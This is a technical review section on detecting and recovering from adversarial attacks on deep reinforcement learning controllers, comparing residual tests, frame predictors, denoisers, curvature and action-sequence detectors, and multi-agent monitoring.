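Related studies address different problems. *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments* (Ottun, Akintola and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to detect poisoning attacks on autonomous drones. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model itself is faulty, whereas the attacks in this report leave the model intact and change what it observes. Sharma and colleagues tested an intrusion detector in 2025 that uses SHAP signatures to find adversarial inputs, but the model it protects labels network traffic and doesn't control anything.

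Attackers can use explanations of policies too. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack on a team of cooperating agents in which the attacker uses saliency scores, a form of feature attribution, to choose which parts of the observation to perturb. They also report that attacks do more damage when they are based on more accurate explanations. An attacker with a copy of the policy could compute the same attributions as the detector and use them to choose which features to perturb.

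The closest recent driving experiment, *AD$^2$* (2026), detects attacks with a small transformer rather than SHAP. The attacks inject adversarial signals into the cameras of self-driving agents that steer directly from camera images. The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agent's actions determined what it observed next. Perturbing only some of the frames seriously degraded the driving, even when the attacker had trained without access to the agent under attack.

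The detector performed well, but these attackers didn't know about it. The paper argues that an adaptive attack would be hard because the attacker would have to produce very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns despite interference from the surroundings. That is reasonable for attacks on a physical camera, but it doesn't apply if the attacker can alter the image digitally after the camera records it, as the attackers in all three SHAP experiments could.

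## Detectors that predict or reconstruct the observation, and how the controller then acts

The SHAP detectors for the drone and the lander look for attacks in how the policy processes an observation. In control, a detector can also compare an observation with earlier ones, which isn't possible with an isolated photograph. A physical system can move only so far between observations, so a drone that was over its landing pad a twentieth of a second ago can't be ten metres away now. A detector that predicts each observation from earlier ones and from the commands can therefore flag a false reading that would look normal by itself. The controller can also use the prediction in place of the reading, which matters because it has to act during flight whether or not its sensors are reliable.

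### The residual test

Control engineers commonly test sensor readings in four steps, which *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) applies to industrial control systems:

1. Predict the reading. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate $\hat x$ of the system's state and updates it at each step $k$ from the last command $u$ and the last reading $y$:

$$\hat x(k)=A\hat x(k-1)+Bu(k-1)+L\big(y(k-1)-C\hat x(k-1)\big),\qquad \hat y(k)=C\hat x(k).$$

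2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, $r(k)=y(k)-\hat y(k)$.
3. Scale the residual by its normal noise, $z(k)=r(k)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r(k)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residual when there is no attack.
4. Raise an alarm if $z(k)$ exceeds a threshold.

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics, $C$ turns a state into a reading, and the gain $L$ sets how far the estimate moves towards each new reading. If the residuals are Gaussian, $z$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. The threshold and the false alarm rate are then exactly related, so a designer can choose the rate and look up the threshold (*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, 2017). *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) uses the same test for nonlinear systems, where the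 relation is approximate.

Suppose the cart is again at position 2.0 with velocity 0.5. A twentieth of a second later, its position should be 2.025, apart from a tiny effect of the force. An attacker adds 0.3, so the reading is 2.325. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.05, this one is six standard deviations from zero and $z=36$. The threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1% is 10.8, so the test flags the reading. The cart's attributions could not distinguish the false position from a genuine one, but the residual can, because the cart could not have moved that far in a twentieth of a second.

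At 20 readings per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. An attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping $z$ below the threshold, as *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes. A later section covers such slow attacks.

The test also weakens as the number of readings grows, because the noise in every reading adds to $z$. With 8 readings, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is 26, and a six-sigma jump in one reading gives an average $z$ of 44. With 100 readings, the threshold is 149 and the average $z$ is 136, so the test would usually miss the jump. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and an adversarial perturbation may change each of them by less than the normal prediction error, so a detector for images needs another way to decide which errors matter.

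### Comparing actions on the observed and the predicted frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used the policy itself for this. Their predictor is a network that takes the last few frames and actions and outputs the current frame, $\hat x_t$. The policy then processes both the observed frame and the predicted one, and the detector flags the observed frame if the two sets of action probabilities differ too much:

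$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)-\pi(\cdot\mid\hat x_t)\rVert_1>H .$$

Suppose a game has three actions, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 on the observed one. The distance is $0.80+0.75+0.05=1.6$, out of a maximum of 2. An error in predicting the background affects this distance only if it changes the action probabilities.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on agents for Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, with a predictor trained on a million frames of each game. The detector needs no attacked examples for training. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, which changed each pixel by at most 0.003 and were active in half of all time steps. They report that the detector compared favourably with three image detectors, including feature squeezing, in all five games. They plot precision (the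 share of flags that are correct) against recall (the true positive rate), but don't give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. In Pong, detection was better when the predictor was more accurate.

These curves count only attacks that changed the agent's action. Lin and colleagues warn that including failed attempts could make a detector look unreasonably good, but the effect depends on how those attempts would otherwise be treated. In a hypothetical example, an attacker perturbs 500 of 1,000 frames and changes the action in 300 of them. The detector flags 285 of the successful attacks, 60 of the 200 failed ones, and 25 of the 500 clean frames.

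| Treatment of failed attacks | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as attacks | 93% | 69% |
| Leave them out | 92% | 95% |
| Count them as normal frames | 77% | 95% |

Leaving out the failed attacks raises recall from 69% to 95%, because a detector that compares actions is unlikely to detect an attack that doesn't change the action. The warning makes sense only against the last row, where counting the failed attacks as attacks would raise precision from 77% to 93%. It is unclear which of the last two rows matches the published curves. Excluding them is defensible for an operator who cares about harm, but it rules out a direct comparison with the SHAP detector for the drone, because that detector's test counted every attacked state.

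For a continuous command, the natural counterpart is the distance between $\pi(x_t)$ and $\pi(\hat x_t)$. This distance would miss a small, steady bias, as the action-shift definition does. Lin and colleagues tested only discrete actions.

### Reconstruction and denoising on simulated robots

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test on continuous control. The defence adds two recurrent autoencoders, a detector and a denoiser, to an existing policy. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags an observation if any coordinate differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The denoiser learns to turn an attacked observation back into the true one. The policy receives the denoised observation if the detector flags the original, and the original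 otherwise.

Xiong and colleagues never ran a robot under attack to collect training data, since a real robot might fall and break. Instead, they recorded 10,000 to 20,000 normal runs of 1,000 steps each, computed adversarial perturbations for the recorded observations, and trained the denoiser on the results. They also needed attacked examples to tune the detector's threshold until it missed almost no attacks. The recordings leave out the unfamiliar positions that a robot reaches once an attack has begun to work.

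The experiments cover four attacks:

- The opposite attack changes the action as much as possible.
- The Q-function attack leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack uses a second policy, trained to choose perturbations that minimise the return.
- The enchanting attack uses a planner to find harmful actions, then perturbs the observations so that the policy outputs them.

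The denoiser's training data came only from the opposite and Q-function attacks, but the defence raised the return against all four attacks, on five simulated robots and with policies trained by PPO and TD3. The optimal attack cut the TD3 policy's return on HalfCheetah to 1,017 without the defence and 8,174 with it.

Xiong and colleagues compare these results with those of ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned attacker. Each cell shows the average return over the four attacks, followed by the lowest of the four.

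| Robot | ATLA | Defence with PPO | Defence with TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,001 / 2,615 | 2,912 / 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 1,988 / 1,430 | 2,414 / 1,393 | 4,411 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,104 / 4,617 | 4,644 / 3,765 | 8,607 / 8,174 |
| Ant | 4,310 / 3,765 | 4,129 / 1,042 | 3,298 / 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 3,311 / 2,719 | 2,999 / 1,695 | 4,786 / 4,042 |

The defence has a higher average than ATLA in six of ten comparisons and a higher minimum in five. Most of these wins are with TD3 policies. With PPO, which ATLA builds on, the defence has the higher average on two robots and the higher minimum on one. The comparison also favours the defence because the attackers didn't know about its detector or denoiser, whereas ATLA has no separate component for an attacker to overlook.

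False alarms do little harm in this design because they only replace a true observation with a slightly wrong one. The detectors were at least 95% accurate on normal runs, so up to one normal observation in 20 set off an alarm, yet the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their usual return. The same false alarm rate would make a drone useless if every alarm triggered an emergency landing.

Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which target the policy and denoiser together and try to evade the detector. In the worst case, these lowered the return by 28% compared with the ordinary attack. But in 23 of 40 cases the return was higher than under the ordinary attack, by as much as 63%, so the adaptive attacks fail Tramèr and colleagues' check that an adaptive attack should do better than an ordinary one. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to randomness in the autoencoders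 and the difficulty of fooling two networks at once.

An error in the attack is another possible cause. The main text describes an attacker who minimises the detector's reconstruction error, but the formulas in the appendix maximise a similar term, and maximising it would not help the attack escape detection. The results are good evidence that denoising works against attackers who don't know about it, but weak evidence for broader claims.

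### Learned models of the dynamics

The residual test needs a model of the dynamics, which for a walking robot usually has to be learned from data. Most research on this is called out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting situations that differ from those in training. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced early benchmarks for it and a detector that monitors a recurrent network's prediction errors.

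*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering fifteen detectors and six environments, including HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with ten separately trained policies for each. The paper's own detector, ACTI, learns one model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another that works backwards from the next state. It scores how far the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods departs from normal.

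The backward model turned out to be unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had no significantly different AUC and a shorter detection delay, and it is the one Mittag and colleagues recommend. Its score starts from $-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, where $q$ is Gaussian around the predicted state, so

$$-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\tfrac12\,r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r+\text{constant}.$$

This is the residual test with a learned predictor, but the detector also compares each score with the normal mean and spread for that time step, and then averages the last 20 results.

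| Detector | Average AUC |
| --- | --- |
| ACTI | 0.958 |
| PEDM, an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models | 0.917 |
| Error of a single forward model | 0.911 |
| Autoencoder on single states | 0.861 |
| Distance from the average normal state | 0.827 |

The averaging contributed most, raising the AUC by 0.040 at a medium severity. Giving the models the action raised it by 0.010 and shortened the delay by six steps. ACTI had the lowest false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but this was still 12.8%, or about 2.6 false flags per second at 20 decisions per second.

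Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually test such detectors. Prediction errors tend to rise during an episode even if nothing is wrong, so a detector can seem to notice an attack because the attack comes late. They avoid this by comparing each score with the score at the same step of a matching episode without an attack. In an earlier experiment on the lunar lander, this correction reduced one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. Under the usual comparison, eight of the fifteen detectors in this study appeared to find anomalies in normal episodes. The in-flight accuracies of the SHAP detector for the Mars lander cover whole landings and lack this correction.

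The anomalies in the main comparison were random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator, none of them an optimised attack. Mittag and colleagues added all but the stuck actuator to recordings after the run, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. The results therefore show which detectors catch faults. An attacker who can compute the same residuals would be a harder test.

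Simple statistics may do as well as a learned model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong baselines on average, with about 600 times less computation. To support a claim that policies need SHAP signatures, SHAP-based detectors would have to outperform detectors that use this little computation.

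### What a controller can do after an alarm

A classifier that detects an attack can refuse to answer. Some agents have a similar option: Tekgul and Marchal suggest suspending a game of Pong after an alarm so that the agent can't lose it. A drone in mid-air has no pause button, and even hovering requires a reliable estimate of its position. The main alternatives need different things to work:

| Response | What it requires | Where it fails |
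| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the predicted observation | An accurate predictor and a trustworthy history | Prediction errors grow over time |
| Denoise the observation | Enough true information left in the attacked reading | A false reading that looks entirely normal |
| Switch to a fallback controller | A trusted sensor or a recent trusted state | An attack on every sensor |
| Repair the command | Genuine observations | A wrong command from a deceived policy |

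Lin and colleagues' agents acted on the predicted frame whenever the detector raised an alarm. These agents performed well even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the frames, but agents that responded to alarms with random actions did not.

Denoising can also run all the time, without a detector. The defense in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) cleans each observation a simulated car receives in three ways and gives the policy the average. One method adds random noise, another uses an autoencoder, and the third keeps only the main directions of variation in normal data. In motorway driving, FGSM cut the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 3% to 50%. Each method alone raised the reward to about 7, while averaging all three raised it to 18.38 and lowered the collision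 rate to 9%.

The average does much better than each of its parts, which is surprising, especially since the noise method leaves the original perturbation in place. The observation has only 25 numbers, the actions are discrete, and FGSM is the only attack tested. Mohan and colleagues report no results for the ensemble without an attack, so any loss of performance in normal driving is unknown.

A fallback controller avoids using the attacked policy. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) examines one that disconnects every sensor after an alarm and computes commands from earlier states. In one test, the vehicle was supposed to fly at 10 metres, but without current readings the controller's altitude estimate stayed below 10 metres after the vehicle had reached that height. The paper argues for first diagnosing which sensors are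 under attack and disconnecting only those. It also stresses that the stored states must come from before the attack, so if a detector takes 20 steps to raise an alarm, it not only lets through 20 steps of bad commands but also means the last 20 stored states may be corrupted.

An attribution signature provides none of these replacements, because it contains no estimate of what the inputs should have been. It doesn't reliably identify the false sensor either, since a genuine reading that the policy depends on may also have a large attribution. A SHAP detector could trigger a denoiser or a fallback controller, but the system would still need a predictor, a denoiser or a trusted sensor, each of which can also be used to detect adversarial inputs.

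### Repairing the command

If the attacker changes the command after the policy has issued it, the observations are genuine, so the defence has to work on the command. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) places a small network, called the monitor, between a drone's policy and its motors. The policy outputs commands for pitch, roll, thrust and overall gain, and the attacker adds a bias to one or all of them in memory.

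Training has two phases. In the teacher phase, an encoder receives the drone's physical state together with information that no real drone would have, such as which command is under attack and by how much. It compresses these into 15 numbers. The policy learns to fly from these numbers, and another part of the network learns to predict from them what the next state would be without an attack. The teacher monitor receives the 15 numbers, the possibly corrupted command and the predicted state, and learns to output the original command.

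In the student phase, a recurrent encoder learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the last 80 physical states and the drone's recent actions. A student monitor learns to imitate the teacher's monitor. Only the student networks and the policy run on the drone. The monitor processes every command, attacked or not, so there is no separate alarm or threshold.

| Commands under attack | Policy alone | ARMOR | ASGARD |
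| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The figures are for missions completed in simulation. ARMOR is a similar teacher-student method designed for attacks on sensors, so it is a weak competitor here. With one corrupted command, ASGARD had no crashes. With all four corrupted, it crashed in 10% of missions and neither crashed nor reached the goal in another 23%. When Salehi and Pattabiraman trained ASGARD on pitch attacks alone, it still completed 60% to 91% of missions under attacks on the other commands. It also completed every mission when the bias on the roll command increased gradually.

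They do not compare the monitor with simply running the policy again just before the motors read the command. In their threat model, the policy and the monitor sit in read-only memory, and only the command is exposed. The monitor's target is the command the policy computed from the same 15 numbers that the monitor receives, so rerunning the policy might recover that command without any training. An attacker who can overwrite the monitor's output would defeat either approach.

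ASGARD also doesn't protect against adversarial observations. If a false position reading makes the policy issue the wrong command, the monitor has learned to pass that command on unchanged.

### When the attack reaches the predictor

Most of these defences rely on recent history, which a long attack also falsifies. In the cart example, suppose each update moves the filter's position estimate a fifth of the way to the reading, and the attacker adds 0.3 to every reading. The residuals on successive steps are 0.300, 0.240, 0.192 and 0.154. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test flags anything above 0.165, so the alarm stops at the fourth step even though the attack continues. By then the estimate is wrong by nearly half the offset, and it keeps moving towards the false reading.

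Lin and colleagues expected this to be a small problem for their frame predictor, because the perturbations target the policy and not the predictor. In their own test, the distance between the action probabilities stayed high during attacks that lasted 200 frames. Tekgul and Marchal then rebuilt the defence and tried it against FGSM, their universal perturbations and two attacks that average gradients over many frames to get a fixed pattern. They averaged returns over ten games, with each pixel changing by at most 0.01:

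| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, defended | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Universal, varies by frame position | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Universal, same for every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Averaged gradients, from the current game | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
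| Averaged gradients, computed in advance | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

The defence recovers completely from FGSM, whose pattern changes with every state, but fails in Pong against the patterns from averaged gradients. It probably fails because the predictor learns to copy whatever stays the same from frame to frame, such as the background, and so copies a constant perturbation into its prediction. The policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames, and the detector finds no difference between them. In Freeway the defence kept much of the score at this size, but at a limit of 0.05 both averaged-gradient attacks reduced the score to 1 or less.

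None of these attacks deliberately targeted the predictor. Lin and colleagues thought an adaptive attacker might try to make it output an adversarial frame, but knew of no predictor that could do so. Recent work makes a related attack on world models, the learned simulators that agents use for planning or training. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes how to perturb an image so that its internal representation matches that of a different target image. The model then predicts the future from the target scene instead of the real one. *ARB4WM* (2026) notes that when an agent plans with a recurrent world model, a perturbed image can affect its running state estimate and predictions as well as its current action.

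One countermeasure is to stop using new readings after the first alarm and predict from the last trusted state. This keeps the attack out, but the predictor's errors then accumulate. Lin and colleagues trained their predictor to look at most five steps ahead, which is a third of a second at their rate of 15 decisions per second. The cart's model is much simpler, but if the initial velocity estimate is off by 0.02, the predicted position is wrong by 0.3 after 15 seconds and is from then on no more accurate than the attacked reading it replaced.

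## Detectors that watch the policy's own behaviour

The constant perturbations that fooled the frame predictor in Pong still changed what the policy did. A detector can look for that change in the policy's loss, neurons or actions without first predicting the observation. SHAP detectors do much the same with attributions, so the detectors in this section are their closest competitors. Most were designed for policies that choose from a list of actions, and some depend on that list more than others.

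### Curvature around an observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) introduced a detector called INRD (Identification of Non-Robust Directions) in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. They present it as the first detector of adversarial observations for deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues' frame-prediction detector is six years older.

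Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers at the observation $x$, and let $J(x')=-\log\pi(a^*\mid x')$ be the cost of that action at a nearby observation $x'$. INRD computes

$$\mathcal L(x)=J(x+\eta)-J(x)-\nabla J(x)\cdot\eta,\qquad \eta=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x))}{\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert_2}.$$

The step $\eta$ goes in the direction FGSM would use to make the preferred action less likely. The gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the cost will rise, and $\mathcal L$ is the actual rise minus this estimate. The difference mostly reflects the curvature of the cost along the step. If the estimated rise is 0.40, an actual rise of 0.10 gives $\mathcal L=-0.30$, and an actual rise of 0.38 gives $\mathcal L=-0.02$.

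Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the threshold by recording the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal L$ over a run without an attack. They flag any observation whose $\mathcal L$ is more than $t$ standard deviations from that mean. If the mean is −0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.07, a value of −0.02 is four standard deviations away. The detector needs no attacked examples, and each decision requires one gradient and two evaluations of the policy.

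They expect $\mathcal L$ to be higher under attack because of how the attacker optimises. Suppose the attacker looks for an observation $x$ that minimises $J(x)+\tfrac c2\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$, where $J$ is now the cost of the action the attacker wants and $x_0$ is the true observation. At a local minimum, this sum can't curve downwards in any direction. The distance term contributes a curvature of $c$, so the curvature of $J$ is at least $-c$ in every direction. Normal observations have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the observations. In the Atari experiments, $\mathcal L$ was negative for most normal observations and higher for attacked ones.

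The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across seven Atari games, at a false positive rate of 1%. The second column is for a simpler version that adds random noise and measures the change in cost. The third is for Roth and colleagues' detector, which Tramèr and colleagues defeated on images.

| Attack | INRD | Random-noise version | Roth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 99–100% | 41–99% | 26–91% |
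| DeepFool | 86–100% | 27–94% | 23–61% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71–99% | 12–79% | 0–12% |
| Elastic Net | 69–94% | 21–74% | 1–21% |

These are strong results at a stricter false positive rate than most of the SHAP studies report, but they fit the theory less well than they might seem to. INRD detects Carlini-Wagner and its variant Elastic Net least often, even though both minimise an objective of almost exactly the assumed form. It also detects nearly all FGSM perturbations, which come from a single step and need not end at a local minimum. The size of the perturbation may matter more than the theory allows for.

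Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried to evade their own detector. Their first attack matched the raw scores of a normal observation, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with images. The detection rate of Roth and colleagues' method fell below 2%, but INRD still caught 86% to 99% of the attacks. In three of the six games, however, INRD caught this attack more often than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, so this attack was a weak test of INRD in those games.

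The second attempt added $\lambda\mathcal L(x)$ to the Carlini-Wagner objective and replaced the sign function with a smooth approximation. The average detection rate over the seven games fell from 86% to 63%. The largest fall was in Alien, from 95% to 45%, and the lowest rate was 38%, in Seaquest. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's effect on the policy by at most 10%. They allowed up to 30,000 iterations per perturbation, which no attacker could run against a live game.

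INRD therefore withstood an informed attacker better than most detectors in this field, but the attack has a flaw. Its objective rewards ever lower values of $\mathcal L$, while the detector flags values too far below the mean as well as above it. Lowering $\mathcal L$ past a certain point therefore makes the observation easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues warn about this inconsistency, and penalising the distance from the normal mean would have avoided it. The search over $\lambda$ probably reduced the flaw's effect, but 63% is best read as an upper estimate.

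### Profiles of hidden activations

*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues) uses the activations of the policy's hidden layers. The agent drives on a simulated motorway. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and picks one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, so the detector gets 512 activations per decision, all of which the policy has already computed.

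They fitted eleven standard anomaly detectors to these activations, using 500 normal samples and no attacks. Each sample came from a different episode, so near-identical successive steps wouldn't inflate the results. One of the simplest detectors measures the distance from a new set of activations to its nearest neighbours among the normal ones. If the detector's score exceeds a threshold, the agent takes an extra "failsafe" action, which represents stopping in the emergency lane.

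The attacks used PGD to make the policy always brake, always accelerate, or alternate between the two lane changes. Eight of the eleven detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the lowest AUC was 0.90. But these figures are only for the largest perturbation, which had an $L_2$ size of 3. The inputs run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of that size is equivalent to moving nine of them across their entire range. A detector that looked only at the reported traffic, without using the policy, might also have detected a change that large.

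Pintor and colleagues also report that the detector prevents crashes. For this test, they set the false positive rate at 10% per decision and ended each episode, which lasts up to 40 steps, at the first alarm. If false alarms were independent, only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of normal drives would finish without one, and the average drive would stop after about ten steps. False alarms on successive steps tend to occur together, so the share that finish is probably higher. Still, a car that stops early crashes less even if it stops for no reason. A comparison with random stops at the same rate would have shown how much of the improvement came from recognising attacks.

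### Sequences of actions

The detector by Tekgul and Marchal, AD³, ignores both the observation and the network, and records only which action follows which. It works as follows:

1. Run 12 normal episodes and estimate the probability of each action given the previous one.
2. Run 24 more normal episodes. In each, keep a running estimate of the same probabilities and measure its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the first estimate. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these values, often the maximum.
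3. In operation, skip the first part of the episode, then compute the divergence at every step.
4. Raise an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a window of steps.

A small example shows why AD³ can't judge a single step. Suppose a policy normally switches to a different action 20% of the time, and an attack raises this to 50%. Once the episode is long enough for the frequencies to settle, the divergence is

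$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}\approx 0.22 .$$

If the first recorded transition in a normal episode happens to be a switch, the observed frequency of switching is 100% and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.2)\approx1.61$, seven times the value under attack. One transition gives almost no information about a distribution, so the detector has to wait until the estimate settles.

In Pong, the detector skips 400 steps and then uses a window of 200, so at 15 decisions per second it can't raise an alarm until about 40 seconds have passed. That delay is acceptable in a game that the agent can suspend, but a drone could crash long before then. In Breakout, Tekgul and Marchal shortened the skip to 60 steps and the window to 40, because an attacked game can end after as few as 112 steps.

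AD³ was tested on three games, with three agents each, against FGSM and four attacks that use universal or averaged patterns. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect in all 15 combinations of agent and attack, including the attacks that defeated frame prediction. In Freeway, they were perfect in 12 of 15. Recall fell to 0.5 and 0.6 for two attacks on one Freeway agent; these attacks changed only a small share of the agent's actions and left its score high. The worst result was in Breakout, where both precision and recall were 0.2 for one attack.

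Each result comes from ten episodes, and a detector that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Tekgul and Marchal also chose the settings for each agent and game by searching for the best combination of precision and recall. If they used the same attacks for that search and for the final scores, the scores are biased upward. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid AD³ by perturbing fewer steps or by luring the agent into a particular state with a short attack.

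### Transitions and rewards

Other detectors examine an action's consequences as well as the action itself. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues record normal transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They estimate how densely these transitions surround a new one, trying several estimators, from Gaussian kernels to counts of neighbours within a fixed radius.

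Villanueva and colleagues are motivated by high-frequency trading, where a deceived agent could lose millions, but their experiments use four small standard tasks: Acrobot, Cart pole, Mountain car and Taxi. The attacks add perturbations at some steps, when the estimated value is high, or when the agent strongly prefers one action. They describe the defence as nearly perfect in simple domains.

The threshold is the lowest density of any recorded transition, so the detector raises no alarm on its own training data. If new normal transitions resemble the recorded ones, a detector built from 10,000 transitions has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on the next one. In practice the chance is somewhat higher, because a density estimate fits its training data better than new data. The rule is also fragile, because a single very unusual transition in the recording lowers the threshold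 used to detect every later attack.

The method would catch the cart whose reported position jumps by 0.3 in a twentieth of a second. It would also wrongly flag a cart that starts far outside its usual range and then moves exactly as physics requires, because the density covers the whole transition, not just the next state given the previous one. The residual test would not flag this second cart.

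After an alarm, the defence replaces the suspicious next state with an average of the next states in the most similar recorded transitions. The printed formula gives more distant neighbours greater weight, which is presumably a mistake. Villanueva and colleagues avoid neural networks throughout because Carlini and Wagner found that neural detectors were the easiest to fool. Their own detector is still vulnerable, because a Gaussian kernel density is smooth and an attacker can follow its gradient.

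Havens and colleagues use a different consequence, the reward. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018), they introduced the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH), which has two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks. A master policy chooses between them, and its only input is the advantage, which compares the return the agent expected with what it then observed. In its common one-step form, this is

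$$A_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(x_{t+1})-\hat V(x_t).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent expects a return of 10, receives a reward of 1 and again expects 10 from the next state. The advantage is $1+9-10=0$, which means the step went as the agent expected. If the reward is −2 and the next state is worth 8, the advantage is $-2+7.2-10=-4.8$, and the master policy may switch. The master policy has no fixed threshold, because it learns when to switch during training, as attacks start and stop. The agent must therefore experience attacks to learn a response to them.

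*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, gives the main argument for monitoring the advantage. Even if an attacker shows the agent a plausible series of states, the true rewards will not match them, so the advantage will still change. This works when harm quickly reduces the reward. If a drone is penalised only for crashing, an attacker can show it images of a normal flight while it heads for a wall. The rewards stay normal and $\hat V$ depends on the false images, so the advantage stays near zero until the impact. An unlucky gust of wind can also lower the advantage without an attack.

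### Agents that watch each other

In a team, other agents can check an agent's behaviour from their own observations. Kazari, Shereen and Dán proposed the first version of this idea, for discrete actions, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent has a recurrent network that predicts the probabilities of a teammate's next action. The score for a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen action's probability and the most likely action's probability. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, choosing the first action scores 0 and choosing the third scores $\ln(0.1/0.6)=-1.79$. An agent raises an alarm when a teammate's average score over a window of steps falls below a threshold.

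In four team games, the detector's AUC was 0.979 or higher when the attacker controlled a teammate's actions, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker perturbed the teammate's observations instead. Attackers trained to avoid the detector usually did less damage. The exception was in a food-gathering game, where one such attack did as much damage as the strongest attack and was detected only about 20% of the time.

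Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions. The recurrent network now predicts a Gaussian distribution for the teammate's action, with mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. Dividing the density at the actual action $a_t$ by the highest density and taking the logarithm gives the normality score

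$$z_t=-\tfrac12\,(a_t-m_t)^{T}\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-m_t).$$

Apart from the factor of $-\tfrac12$, this is the statistic in the residual test, with an action in place of a sensor reading. If the actions are Gaussian with $d$ components, the score has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$, whatever the agent is doing. The detector can therefore test for a shift in the mean, even though the predicted actions change at every step.

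It does this with CUSUM, a sequential test that accumulates deviations:

$$c^-_t=\max\Big\{0,\ c^-_{t-1}+\frac{-d/2-z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}}-w\Big\}.$$

A second sum, $c^+_t$, does the same for scores above the mean, and the detector raises an alarm if either sum exceeds its threshold. The detector subtracts a constant $w$ from each sum at every step so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. For example, take $d=2$, $w=0.5$ and a threshold of 9. An attack that lowers the score from its mean of −1 to −4 adds a net 2.5 per step and sets off the alarm at the fourth step. An attack that lowers it to −1.4 adds only 0.4 per step before the detector subtracts 0.5, so on average the sum doesn't build up. The second sum catches an agent that follows the predicted mean too exactly. A score of 0 at every step adds a net 0.5 each time and sets off the alarm at the nineteenth step.

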